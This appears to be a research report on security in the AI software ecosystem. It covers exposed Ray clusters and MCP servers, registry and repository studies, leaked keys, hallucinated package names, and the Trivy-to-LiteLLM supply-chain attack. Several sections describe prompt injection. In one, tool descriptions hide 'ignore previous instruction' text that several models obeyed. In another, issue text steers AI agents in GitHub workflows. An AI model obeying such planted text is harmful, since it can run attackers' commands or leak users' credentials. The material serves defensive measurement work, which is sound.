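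The figure of 230,000 counts addresses that look like Ray, not companies open to attack. Counting such addresses is easier than telling which would run a stranger's job, and it is harder still to tell which belong to a company with something to lose. Counts of other model servers need the same care. An address that answers like Ollama, for example, may be a decoy or a hobbyist's computer.

### Ray changes the default

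Ray 2.52.0 added an optional token login, in which every machine and user of the cluster shares the same secret. VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVEs, issued a CVE because the login was off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE was later withdrawn because the setting was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and because the CVE overlapped with the older, disputed record.

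Ray has since begun turning the login on by default. According to its documentation, version 2.59 does this for local clusters and version 2.61 does it for all clusters. Under 2.59, a cluster's main machine could still start without a token and log a warning, but under 2.61 it refuses to start without one unless the owner has deliberately turned the login off. The documentation still advises against putting a cluster directly on the internet without encryption, because Ray sends the token in readable form over ordinary HTTP and the token never expires.

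Ray has also had a critical code flaw that attackers could exploit even on computers that don't accept connections from outside, so internet scans can't find all the computers at risk. CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-62593* (2025) describes how a malicious website open in Firefox or Safari could use DNS rebinding to run code through Ray on a developer's own computer. Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that CISA, the US cyber-defence agency, added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies until 20 August to patch or stop using the software.

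### How the July 2026 scan of MCP servers worked

MCP servers have no fixed port and no complete directory, so Padilla collected possible addresses from eleven sources: public logs of web certificates, GitHub, Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, three MCP directories and three internet-scanning services. A program removed duplicates and tried to open a standard MCP connection to each address. Padilla counted a server as confirmed if its reply followed the protocol.

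| Run in July 2026 | Candidate addresses | Confirmed servers | Servers rated critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 | Not recorded |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 | 17 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 | 41 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 | 35 |

Many servers appeared in more than one run, and removing the repeats left 640. Padilla tested 414 of these. The others had refused every test request, sent malformed replies or gone offline. The testing program had 34 modules, of which 13 examined a server's descriptions and settings and 21 were designed to send it requests. Padilla left out tests that might have taken a server offline.

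The program gave each finding a confidence score, and Padilla checked the high-scoring ones by hand. This produced 68 reportable vulnerabilities. At the time of writing, Padilla had published 19 and was withholding the other 49 to give the maintainers time to fix them.

One of the published flaws was an SQL injection in a document-search server. A harmless test input made the server return far more data than a normal query, which is convincing evidence that the input changed the database query. Another was a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw in a server that processes documents. When Padilla made it send a request to the cloud platform's metadata service, the reply took 11.9 seconds, versus 0.3 seconds for a comparison address.

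Padilla concludes that an attacker could have obtained cloud credentials. The delay is good evidence that the server tried to make the request. However, a metadata service normally answers almost at once, so a long wait could also mean that the request got no answer. Padilla didn't retrieve any credentials, for ethical reasons, so the conclusion that an attacker could have done so remains an inference.

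### Missing OAuth is not the same as a missing login

Of the 414 servers that Padilla tested, 380 (91.8%) didn't use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application without giving it a password. A server without OAuth may still require an API key or a fixed token, although Padilla calls such servers "functionally unauthenticated" in the conclusion. In the 21 July run, 106 of the 464 confirmed servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without a credential. No other run has a count of such servers.

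Padilla reports that some of the fixed tokens were empty or easy to guess. A determined stranger could therefore probably use more than 106 of the servers, though likely still well below nine in ten.

The selection of servers also inflates the 91.8%. Padilla's scanner set aside any address that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which is how a well-protected server should respond. Padilla also writes that all tests were run on servers "with no authentication requirement". If so, a server almost had to lack OAuth to be in the sample, and the percentage can't describe MCP servers in general.

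A larger and more representative scan, reported in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), started with 28,715 candidate addresses from two scanning services and confirmed 7,973 live servers. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake. Of the live servers, 40.55% required no authentication, 29% used a fixed token or key, and 30.45% used OAuth.

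Those figures imply that about 70% of servers lack OAuth, a lower share than in Padilla's sample, but the share open to everyone is higher. The two scans found servers in different ways. They may also have defined "open" differently, because some servers answer anyone's opening message and require a key only when a client tries to use a tool.

Zhou and colleagues also examined a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One, which a company had meant for internal use, gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 customer records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers reported it and received a CVE, so vulnerability records do occasionally include an owner's configuration mistake.

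Servers that use OAuth can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Almost all (96.6%) had flaws related to automatic registration, which lets a new client program register with the server without a person approving it first. MCP servers often offer this because many different applications may need to connect.

The 119 servers were not a random sample and were probably among the more permissive. The researchers started from the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised automatic registration, because they couldn't test the others at scale. They then had to drop 316 that enforced strict company access controls, along with duplicates and servers that failed to connect. Still, none of the 119 had a sound login, so a count of servers with OAuth overstates the number that do.

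### Shell tools and vulnerabilities are not servers

Padilla counted 687 tool instances that offered system command execution without authentication. An attacker who can call such a tool needs no code flaw, because the tool is meant to run commands. The figure counts tools rather than servers, and one server can offer many tools. Padilla describes the servers rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell execution, and found at most 41 of them in any run.

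The count of 687 tools is also based mainly on what the servers advertise to strangers. Padilla identified the tools from their names, descriptions and inputs, and sent only harmless test commands. Some tools may run commands only inside a sandbox that holds nothing of value, and others may fail when called, so the count likely exceeds the number of tools an attacker could use to do damage.

Padilla filed the 68 vulnerabilities as advisories about software packages rather than servers. One flawed package may run on several servers, and one server may have several flaws, so 68 out of 414 would be a meaningless percentage. Padilla also counts affected servers by type of flaw, such as 38 for command injection and 29 for SSRF, but these counts come from the automated tests, and the same server can appear under several types. Padilla has not yet measured how often the tests are wrong and advises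 readers to treat the counts as estimates.

### Servers that vanished

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing on 24 July. Padilla attributes most of this to short-lived deployments: previews of unfinished software, servers that exist only during an automated test, and developers' laptops going offline. Owners may also have fixed some servers by adding a login, or moved them to new addresses. Padilla identified servers by web address, so a server that moved would count as missing. Padilla describes nine missing critical servers as repaired or shut down in the paper's introduction, but acknowledges in the results section that disappearance alone can't confirm a repair.

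Padilla's totals suggest that the scanner may also have missed servers that were still running. The last two runs found 489 different servers between them, so the other 151 of the 640 must have appeared only in the first two runs, which found at most 212. At least 71% of the servers found by 18 July were therefore absent from both later runs, even though the 21 July run confirmed more than three times as many servers as the run before it. Servers may go online and offline that quickly, but the same pattern would appear if the scanner changed between runs or timed out on slow replies.

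The servers rated critical were more likely to remain, with only nine of the 41 (22%) gone after three days. Padilla suggests that the most dangerous servers last longest because people rely on them for real work. The difference is larger than chance would usually produce, but it may have another explanation. The rating depends on the scanner reading a server's list of tools, so a server that responds reliably is more likely both to receive the rating and to appear in the next scan.

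Whatever its cause, this turnover makes it hard to warn server owners. By the time a researcher has identified the owner, the server may be gone, and the same code may be running at another address that nobody has linked to it.

### What registry studies find without contacting servers

Public registries list MCP servers that people can install, usually with a link to the code. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 listings from six registries in the summer of 2025. They ran a code scanner over the servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, and checked whether each suspected flaw was in a tool that a model could call. They reported 833 vulnerable servers.

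The 833 vulnerable MCP servers make up about 2.7% of the roughly 31,000 that Li and Gao use as the base for their rates in four registries, which include 4.44% for mcp.so and 1.2% for MCP Store. Dividing 833 by the full 67,057 would give about 1%, but that is the wrong base because the 833 all come from four of the six registries, and some listings had dead links, contained no tools or could not be processed by the software. Some listings also point to the same code, so the 833 may include repeats.

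Li and Gao checked 41 of the flagged servers by hand and confirmed 37, so most of the flags seem to be correct. However, the check doesn't measure how many flaws the scanner missed.

A search of the tool descriptions for hidden instructions to the model found 18 servers. The search terms were variations on "ignore previous instruction" and labels meant to attract a model's attention. Most of the servers were demonstrations, including one built to teach people about insecure servers. Five others only told the model to use another tool, which could lead an application to call the wrong one.

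The attack can work despite the low number. Li and Gao tried poisoned descriptions on four popular applications with models from 2024 and 2025, testing each combination five times, and several models followed the instructions in most attempts. Instructions in a tool's error messages worked even more often. A search of listings can't find instructions that the server produces only while it runs, or descriptions that the owner changes later.

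Li and Gao also found weaknesses in the registries themselves. Most listings in the four registries link to GitHub, which frees the name of a deleted account after 90 days. In 212 cases, anyone could have registered the account name behind a dead link. In another 304, the owner had switched to a new name and left the old one free. An attacker who claims such a name can put malicious code behind a listing that people already trust. This works even if the original server is secure, so neither a code scanner nor a test of the running server would reveal the problem.

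*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) collected 16,950 server entries from six registries and discarded more than half as placeholders, unchanged copies or otherwise of little value. A search of the code of the remaining 8,060 servers found that 4,095, about half, called at least one sensitive function.

A server that can perform sensitive operations isn't necessarily vulnerable. The largest group, more than 2,700 servers, made network requests, which a connector to an online service has to do. About 1,480 contained functions that can run text as code, and about 1,410 contained functions that start system commands. These two groups deserve more attention, but a server may call such a function with a fixed command that no outsider can influence. Li and Gao's scanner looked for cases where input from the model reaches a dangerous function,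 which is one reason it flagged far fewer servers.

The study by Guo and colleagues is also inconsistent. Its introduction puts the share of servers with potentially sensitive calls at 11.2%, far below half. It reports that 21.9% of the servers had been inactive for more than a year, but data collection ended in September 2025, less than a year after Anthropic published MCP, so those servers would have had to become inactive before the protocol was public. The order of magnitude of the 4,095 figure is plausible because network requests are so common, but it is safer not to rely on the exact number.

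### Why live and static counts differ

| Study | What the researchers examined | Contact with live servers | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers | Yes, to check the login | 3,233 with no authentication |
| Padilla | 640 live servers, 414 of them tested | Yes, with test requests | 68 reportable vulnerabilities |
| Li and Gao | 67,057 listings | No | 833 servers with vulnerable code |
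| Guo and colleagues | 8,060 listed projects | No | 4,095 servers calling sensitive functions |

A listing is a piece of software, while a live server is one owner's copy of it. The number of listings therefore doesn't show how many servers are running. A popular project with one listing may run in hundreds of places, and an abandoned project may run nowhere even if it has four listings. Companies also build servers for their own use and never list them. The server with the 5,000 customer records was internal, and a study of public code could easily have missed it.

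A server's code and its deployment can also differ in safety. An injection flaw is a much smaller risk on a server behind a good login on a private network, while a server with flawless code is still unsafe if it is built to run commands and its owner lets anyone connect. An outside scan may miss the first server and will find the second, whereas a code review finds the flaw in the first and no flaw in the second. The two methods can also disagree because a registry links to the project's current code, while a live server may be running an old release.

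Local servers are the largest group that internet scans miss, and Padilla thinks they may be the majority of all MCP servers. An attacker may still be able to reach a code flaw in a local server through prompt injection.

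## What repository studies find about development practices

Anyone who installs a library or a local MCP server depends on how its maintainers choose dependencies, where they keep keys, and whose text or code can influence their builds. Public repositories record many of these practices, so researchers can examine thousands of projects without contacting a running server. Many untidy practices are harmless, but a practice helps an attacker if it lets an outsider change code that other people will run, or if it leaves a working key where an outsider can find it.

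### Dependencies with known flaws

A Python project usually lists the packages it needs in a configuration file. Unless the file names an exact version of each package (pinning), the next installation may bring in a malicious new release. But a pinned project keeps the flaws of its chosen versions until someone edits the file.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the dependencies of 52 open-source language models in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. They read the import statements in each model's repository and found 482 packages, 94 of which come with Python. They collected the 890 flaws that the security company Snyk had recorded for those packages.

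Three packages account for 632 of the 890 flaws (71%): TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework; Django, which runs websites; and Ansible, which automates server administration. This is partly because the researchers counted a package's whole history of flaws even if only one model's code imported it, and 60% of the packages appeared only once. TensorFlow alone had 200 of the 239 flaws disclosed in 2021. The total is therefore better evidence of how thoroughly people have searched TensorFlow for flaws than of the risk to a typical language model.

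The median flaw had been in its package for 56.2 months, almost five years, before anyone publicly disclosed it. This does not mean that maintainers ignored warnings for that long. Developers had released a fix before disclosure for 68.9% of the flaws. They fixed another 28% a median of 25 days after disclosure and never fixed the remaining 3.1%.

The language-model projects were slower to benefit from these fixes. Of the 33 projects with a configuration file (the paper also gives the number as 30), 25 allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. About 20% of the exact version numbers pointed to a flawed release, and 28.5% of the version ranges included one. The figure for ranges probably overstates the danger, because an installer normally picks the newest version in the range. A flaw also matters only if the project uses the affected function, and the researchers didn't check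 whether it did.

To see how maintainers reacted, Liu and colleagues searched for accepted code changes that dealt with security flaws. They found 100, all in nine of the 52 projects. Seventy-nine of the changes updated a dependency, a median of 11 days after the fixed version came out. That is quick, but it covers only the maintainers who reacted, and they mostly ran the popular projects. The search relied on words such as "vulnerability" and "CVE", so it would also have missed package updates that didn't mention security.

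Outdated packages are also common in a much larger sample. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) analysed 972,546 public AI applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, where developers publish models and small apps that use them. Of these applications, 139,475 (14.3%) ran versions of Gradio with known remote code execution flaws. Gradio is a toolkit for building an app's web page. The researchers identified these apps by version number and did not attack them, so some may not be exploitable in practice.

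### Release tags that move

Many open-source projects build their software with GitHub Actions. A workflow file lists the build steps, and many steps call an "action", a ready-made component from someone else's repository. The file usually identifies the action by a release tag such as "v4". The action's owner, or anyone who breaks into the owner's account, can move that tag to different code at any time. Every project that uses the tag then runs the new code at its next build, often with access to the project's keys. In 2025 an attacker did this to tj-actions/changed-files, a widely used action. A commit ID, unlike a tag, always refers to the same code.

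Other workflow settings determine what malicious code can steal once it runs. The standard action for copying a project's source onto the build machine saves an access token to disk unless the maintainer turns this off. If the build also holds a long-lived publishing token, anyone who copies that token can publish releases from their own computer until the owner revokes it.

An outsider may be able to steal a repository's secrets without compromising an action. GitHub normally withholds secrets from a build that an outsider's pull request sets off. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) describes an alternative trigger that runs the workflow with the main repository's privileges and may give it access to the repository's secrets. Maintainers use this trigger for chores such as labelling pull requests. If the job also runs the code in the pull request, that code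 can read any secrets available to the workflow.

Security fixes to a project's workflows often don't reach its release branches, which are separate copies of the code for older versions that some users still need. Each branch has its own workflow files. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows*, ran a scanner over 1.9 million workflow changes and identified 69,865 security fixes in 24,238 projects. They then checked 474,490 release branches and found that 224,392 (47.3%) still had a weakness the maintainers had already fixed on the main branch. Two of the researchers checked the scanner by hand on 200 files and found that 96.8% of its alarms were correct and that it caught 99.1% of the weaknesses.

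Among branches that still contained the relevant workflow, 91.6% still had movable tags and 93.6% still had saved credentials. Where maintainers had replaced a stored publishing token with temporary credentials on the main branch, 53.5% of the release branches still lacked the change. These percentages don't apply to projects in general, because the study covers only weaknesses that a maintainer had fixed somewhere.

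Counting by branch also gives a few projects a lot of weight, since a single fix could be missing from as many as 2,971 branches. Among projects, 29.6% had at least one branch that the fix never reached. Many of those branches may be dormant, since almost half of the vulnerable branches in a sample had received no changes for two years. A dormant branch may never run its workflow again.

### AI agents in the build pipeline

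Some workflows now give incoming issues and pull requests to an AI agent, which sorts them, answers them or proposes code. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue on a public project, so these workflows expose the build pipeline to prompt injection.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,392 workflows that use AI actions, from 10,792 repositories. The researchers' tool traced whether an outsider's text could reach an agent, or reach a script that acts on a model's reply. It flagged 519 workflows. After manual review, the researchers judged 496 of them exploitable, about 3.7% of the workflows analysed. To estimate what the tool had missed, they reviewed 400 alarms that only other scanners had raised and found 13 real cases.

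Of the 496 workflows, 419 passed a model's reply to a script. Typically, a workflow asks a model to choose labels for a new issue, and a later step runs a command to apply them. An attacker can influence the labels by writing instructions into the issue. In 78.8% of cases, the attacker's influence could reach an operation that changes something on GitHub, and in 61.9% it could reach a command or tool. The possible damage varies widely, and a change on GitHub can be as minor as a wrong label.

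The best protection was usually a restriction built into the AI action, such as not running for users who can't change the repository. Before accounting for restrictions, the researchers found 881 workflows with a path from an outsider's text to an agent or script. Restrictions blocked 362 of these paths. Built-in restrictions helped block 335 of them, and restrictions added by the workflow's author helped block 56. Only 21 of the 1,033 AI actions examined offered an explicit way to control who could call them. The choices of a few action developers therefore affect many projects.

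The researchers had difficulty reporting the problems. Of the 187 previously unknown cases they chose to disclose first, 102 were in repositories with no private channel for security reports. They formally reported the other 85. By the time of writing, maintainers had sent 26 responses, and 24 cases had been accepted or fixed.

### Keys left in files and logs

MCP configuration files often contain connectors' credentials, and a developer who uploads such a file to a public repository publishes those credentials. An attacker who finds working credentials doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the service treats the attacker as the legitimate user.

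GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, confirmed that 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked at the time. The most common of these were Google API keys and PostgreSQL database logins. The company partly blames official setup guides, which often have users put a key directly into the configuration file.

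Deleting a key from a file doesn't revoke the key. When GitGuardian retested secrets from 2022 that were valid then, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Fixed keys are also common in connectors. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

GitGuardian also found 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Better detection may explain part of this rise. The company added 105 detectors that year, many for AI services, and these identify some keys that it would previously have counted as generic. It reprocessed its data back to 2021 to keep the years comparable, which should limit the effect. GitGuardian puts the precision of its false-alarm filter at about 99%, based on its own tests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the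 LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) cautions that an earlier edition of the figures was a vendor's measurement rather than a census, and that a detected secret may not have been live or exploited.

Gu and colleagues found 3,418 different keys written into the code or packaged files of 4,846 AI apps, about 0.5% of those they studied. Such keys spread through copying. For example, an official Replicate app contained an access token for the Replicate team's Hugging Face account, and the same token appeared in 76 other apps.

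Hugging Face lets developers store secrets separately from their code, but an app can still print a secret to a log that anyone can read. The researchers' program flagged 936 apps for this. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed 94 (18.8%). The others often printed just the first few characters of the key, or printed it only after an error. If the same rate holds for the remaining 436, about 176 of the 936 apps were leaking secrets this way.

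Printing a key is riskier when an AI agent runs the program. Agent frameworks feed a program's printed output back to the model, so a key that a developer printed while debugging becomes part of the conversation. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that such debugging messages caused 73.5% of the accidental leaks in agent skills. The researchers randomly sampled 17,022 skills from a marketplace of 170,226, searched them for signs of credentials, ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox and had three reviewers judge the results.

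The sandbox stage flagged 1,427 skills, of which the reviewers confirmed 520 (3.1% of the sample). Authors had built 83 of those to do harm, and the other 437 resulted from carelessness. The true share could be higher because the researchers did not further examine the 8,343 skills that contained none of their search keywords. After developers deleted some keys from the original repositories, the keys remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made.

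### MCP servers that change after approval

A user typically approves an MCP server once, after reading its description and perhaps its list of tools. If the owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, later changes what the server does, the approval may still stand. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the official MCP registry to measure how often servers change. It covers all 21,643 servers listed in August 2026, with source code for 14,353 of them. GitHub users give stars to projects they like. The median server had one star and almost half had none, so many of these servers probably have few users.

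Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had a change in their description, packages or network address. Kraishan calls a change silent when the server's identifiers stay the same but its description or destination changes, and 40.6% of the servers had at least one such change. For most of these servers, the description changed, which may be no more than a corrected typo.

A change of host is more serious, and 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different one while keeping the same registry name. A client that has already installed such a server gets no warning that its requests, and possibly its credentials, now go to another machine. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

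Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. That fits authors correcting a new listing better than attackers patiently building trust. However, the registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the census could not detect changes to them, which matter most to a user who has approved a particular tool. The 40.6% figure therefore includes many harmless edits and omits an unknown number of dangerous ones.

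Kraishan also searched the source code for eight types of weakness with a pattern-matching scanner, which found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions. To measure the scanner's accuracy on the other seven types, Kraishan checked 42 alarms of each type by hand, 294 in all, and found that 56% were real. Kraishan then multiplied the observed rate for each type by the share of alarms that were real.

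| Weakness | Servers flagged | Alarms that were real | Corrected share of servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without protection | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Unpinned dependency | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Passing on a caller's credential | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Insecure handling of secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
| Command injection | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |

The correction lowers the share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. It matters most for command injection, because matching a pattern in the code can't establish whether an outsider controls the command. Studies that report unchecked scanner results may therefore overcount these flaws several times over.

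One person did all the labelling for the corrected figures, and the correction removes false alarms without adding missed flaws. Kraishan checked 120 files that had raised no alarm and found real problems in two, or 1.7%. That rate is per file, and the average repository contributed about 19 files, so the share of servers with a missed flaw could be considerably higher.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. Kraishan suggests that the silent changes and the severe findings both reflect a less disciplined project. Star counts had almost no correlation with the number of findings, and having a licence or recent maintenance was no better a guide to safety.

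### Package names that coding assistants invent

Coding assistants sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can look for names that a model invents repeatedly, register one on PyPI or npm and upload malware. Developers who follow the assistant's advice will then install the malware. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack "slopsquatting".

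In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages it mentioned did not exist. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had used the same prompts on 16 older models and found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open-weight model in the newer study, from DeepSeek, did about as well as the commercial models.

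The current rates are about a fifth lower than those in earlier versions of Churilov's paper, which relied on outdated package lists and treated some correct code as a mistake. A Python package's name in code can differ from its name in the registry. For example, developers install PyYAML but import "yaml". Churilov has since checked every name against the live registries, using two methods on two separate days.

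All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package with one of these names could reach users of several assistants. Outsiders can't register all of them, because some belong to a protected namespace and PyPI prohibits others. About half are one character away from a real package's name, so people who mistype that name could also install a malicious package.

Of 2,282 package names that the models invented, 25 (1.1%) were registered within about six months. One of these packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register such names to keep attackers from using them, so registration alone doesn't show an attack.

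Churilov's list of names had been public by accident for most of that time, so it was possible to test whether publication attracted attackers. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that the test could have detected only a rise as large as 1% to about 10%. The models also still recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed the packages.

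Checking that a suggested package exists is not enough to show that it is safe. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested small models that run on a developer's own computer and found that half of the package names they invented already existed on PyPI as low-quality or lookalike packages. That rate is not comparable with Churilov's 1.1%, because some of the 300 prompts in *Names Can Hurt* were designed to bait the models into mistakes, and Churilov counted only names that were unregistered at the start. Neither figure shows how often developers install such packages. Churilov also did not test agents that can look up a package before installing it, and those agents might make fewer mistakes.

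### Are AI projects worse than other software?

None of these studies uses the same tools to compare AI projects with non-AI projects of similar age, size and popularity. The evidence shows that these weaknesses are widespread in AI projects, but not that they are more common there than in other projects.

Liu and colleagues compare their median of 56.2 months before a flaw's disclosure with 39 months in an earlier study of 698 Python packages. But the packages that language models use are mostly ordinary Python packages, so the two groups may overlap. The later study also had more years for old flaws to come to light, and TensorFlow, which fixed 117 low-severity flaws in a single release, dominates its data.

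GitGuardian found that 3.2% of code changes made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public changes. For much of the year, the Claude Code changes were about twice as long, so each had more room for a secret. By December, their leak rate had fallen to 13 secrets per 1,000 changes, about the same as for people working without Claude Code.

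Comparing rates from separate studies can be misleading. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 5.6% of the public repositories it monitored in 2025, while Gu and colleagues found hard-coded keys in 0.5% of AI apps. This doesn't show that AI apps are ten times safer, because the two teams used different detectors, one counted repositories and the other counted apps, and Hugging Face already scans for secrets.

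*Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) comes closer to a fair method, although it studies scientific software rather than AI. It applies OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated rating of repository practices, to 5,937 research projects and to Apache Software Foundation projects. The median score was 2.9 for the research projects and 3.9 for the Apache projects. Apache is an established organisation with shared rules, so this compares research software with a well-run group of projects rather than with typical software. Typical software has plenty of the same problems. The projects with unfixed release branches were a broad sample of GitHub, and *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* takes several of its examples of unsafe workflows from popular tools for building websites and phone apps.

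## What incident reports show about packages, pipelines and agent add-ons

In March 2026, attackers used several of these practices in a chain of break-ins. They stole keys from the build pipeline of Trivy, an open-source security scanner. Five days after their first malicious Trivy release, they published malicious versions of LiteLLM. A criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. Each project in the chain used other people's software and supplied its own, so keys stolen from one could give access to the next.

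### How the attackers got into Trivy

Trivy checks software for known flaws, and many projects run it automatically at every build. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub Actions workflows and took a privileged access token, according to *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) calls the method a "Pwn Request", the usual name for abusing GitHub's privileged pull-request trigger. In *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026), BoostSecurity writes that its own workflow scanner, poutine, had flagged the problem months earlier and that it remained unfixed.

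The February attack came from a GitHub account named hackerbot-claw. In *Hackerbot-Claw*, Cohen (2026) counted 14 pull requests and two malicious releases of an editor extension, aimed at six projects over about 37 hours of activity. The attacker ran code in three of the projects, including Trivy, where it also deleted 178 releases, according to daily.dev (2026). On 1 March, the Open Source Security Foundation warned in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) that the campaign was scanning public repositories for weak workflows.

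The scanning was clearly automated, but AI's role in the campaign is less certain. Sharma (2026) describes an autonomous, AI-powered bot in *hackerbot-claw*, while Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". The pull requests show what the account did, but not whether a model or a person chose each step.

Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its keys, but later found that it had missed some, leaving the attacker with working credentials. Nobody has publicly established which credential the attackers used in March, or whether the people behind hackerbot-claw belonged to TeamPCP. In one version of its article, BoostSecurity called it "highly likely" that the token stolen in February was used again. In another, it wrote that the attacker regained access by a route still under investigation.

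### The scanner that stole keys

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 release tags of Trivy's main GitHub Action to malicious code, along with all seven tags of a companion action. Aqua's account of the incident gives the first number as 76 in one place and 75 in another. The attacker copied the author, date and message of each original commit, so the project's history looked normal at a glance. Pipelines that used one of these tags instead of a commit ID ran the malicious code at their next build. The attacker also used a hijacked service account to start Trivy's release automation, which built and published a malicious version, 0.69.4.

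The poisoned action ran the malicious code first and then the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. On GitHub's build machines, the malware read secrets from the memory of the build process. On machines that projects ran themselves, it searched more than 50 file locations for cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers. These steps ran automatically and did not need an AI model.

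Aqua writes that it contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC, but according to its own list of exposure times, the malicious Trivy program was available until 21:42 and the main action until 05:40 the next morning. Shortly after midnight, 96 accounts flooded the public discussion of the incident within 27 seconds, according to a timeline by ramimac (2026). People could hardly have coordinated that by hand. On 22 March, the attacker published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

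### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Datadog Security Labs traces the campaign from Trivy to npm packages, Aqua's internal GitHub repositories, the security company Checkmarx and finally two PyPI packages, LiteLLM and the telephony library telnyx. The attackers tampered with GitHub Actions at Checkmarx much as they had at Trivy, according to Akamai (2026).

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the project's keys probably leaked. Its build pipeline installed the Trivy scanner without pinning the version, and all build steps shared one environment. That environment held long-lived keys for publishing to PyPI and other registries, so Trivy could read them even though it didn't need them.

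LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) on the March incident says the maintainers "believe" the compromise began with Trivy. It adds that a maintainer's PyPI account may also have been compromised. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the Trivy explanation without hedging. The timing and the similar malware support that explanation, but no one has published a record of the theft itself.

The attackers had a working credential, so they could upload packages directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March with malicious code in the gateway's server file. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could run even if nobody used LiteLLM. The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and anything stored in environment variables. On a gateway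 machine, these can include the provider keys that LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw also put at risk.

LiteLLM's official Docker image was unaffected because it pinned its dependencies. Some people who had not chosen LiteLLM received the malicious versions because an agent framework or MCP server they used depended on it.

Accounts differ on how long the releases were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, PyPI says 2 hours 32 minutes, and NHS Digital (2026) gives times that are almost three hours apart. PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI imposed the quarantine. PyPI also received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so LiteLLM's 40 minutes is too short.

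Estimates of the number of downloads also changed. An early article, InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026), reported more than 40,000, but PyPI later counted more than 119,000. PyPI compared this count with LiteLLM's usual traffic of about 1,700 installs a minute and estimated that 40% to 50% of installs took the newest version.

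One company's pipeline may install the same package hundreds of times a day, so the number of downloads can be much higher than the number of victims. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of pipelines. The number of pipelines is hard to reconcile with 119,000 downloads, unless many pipelines installed stored copies.

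### How people noticed

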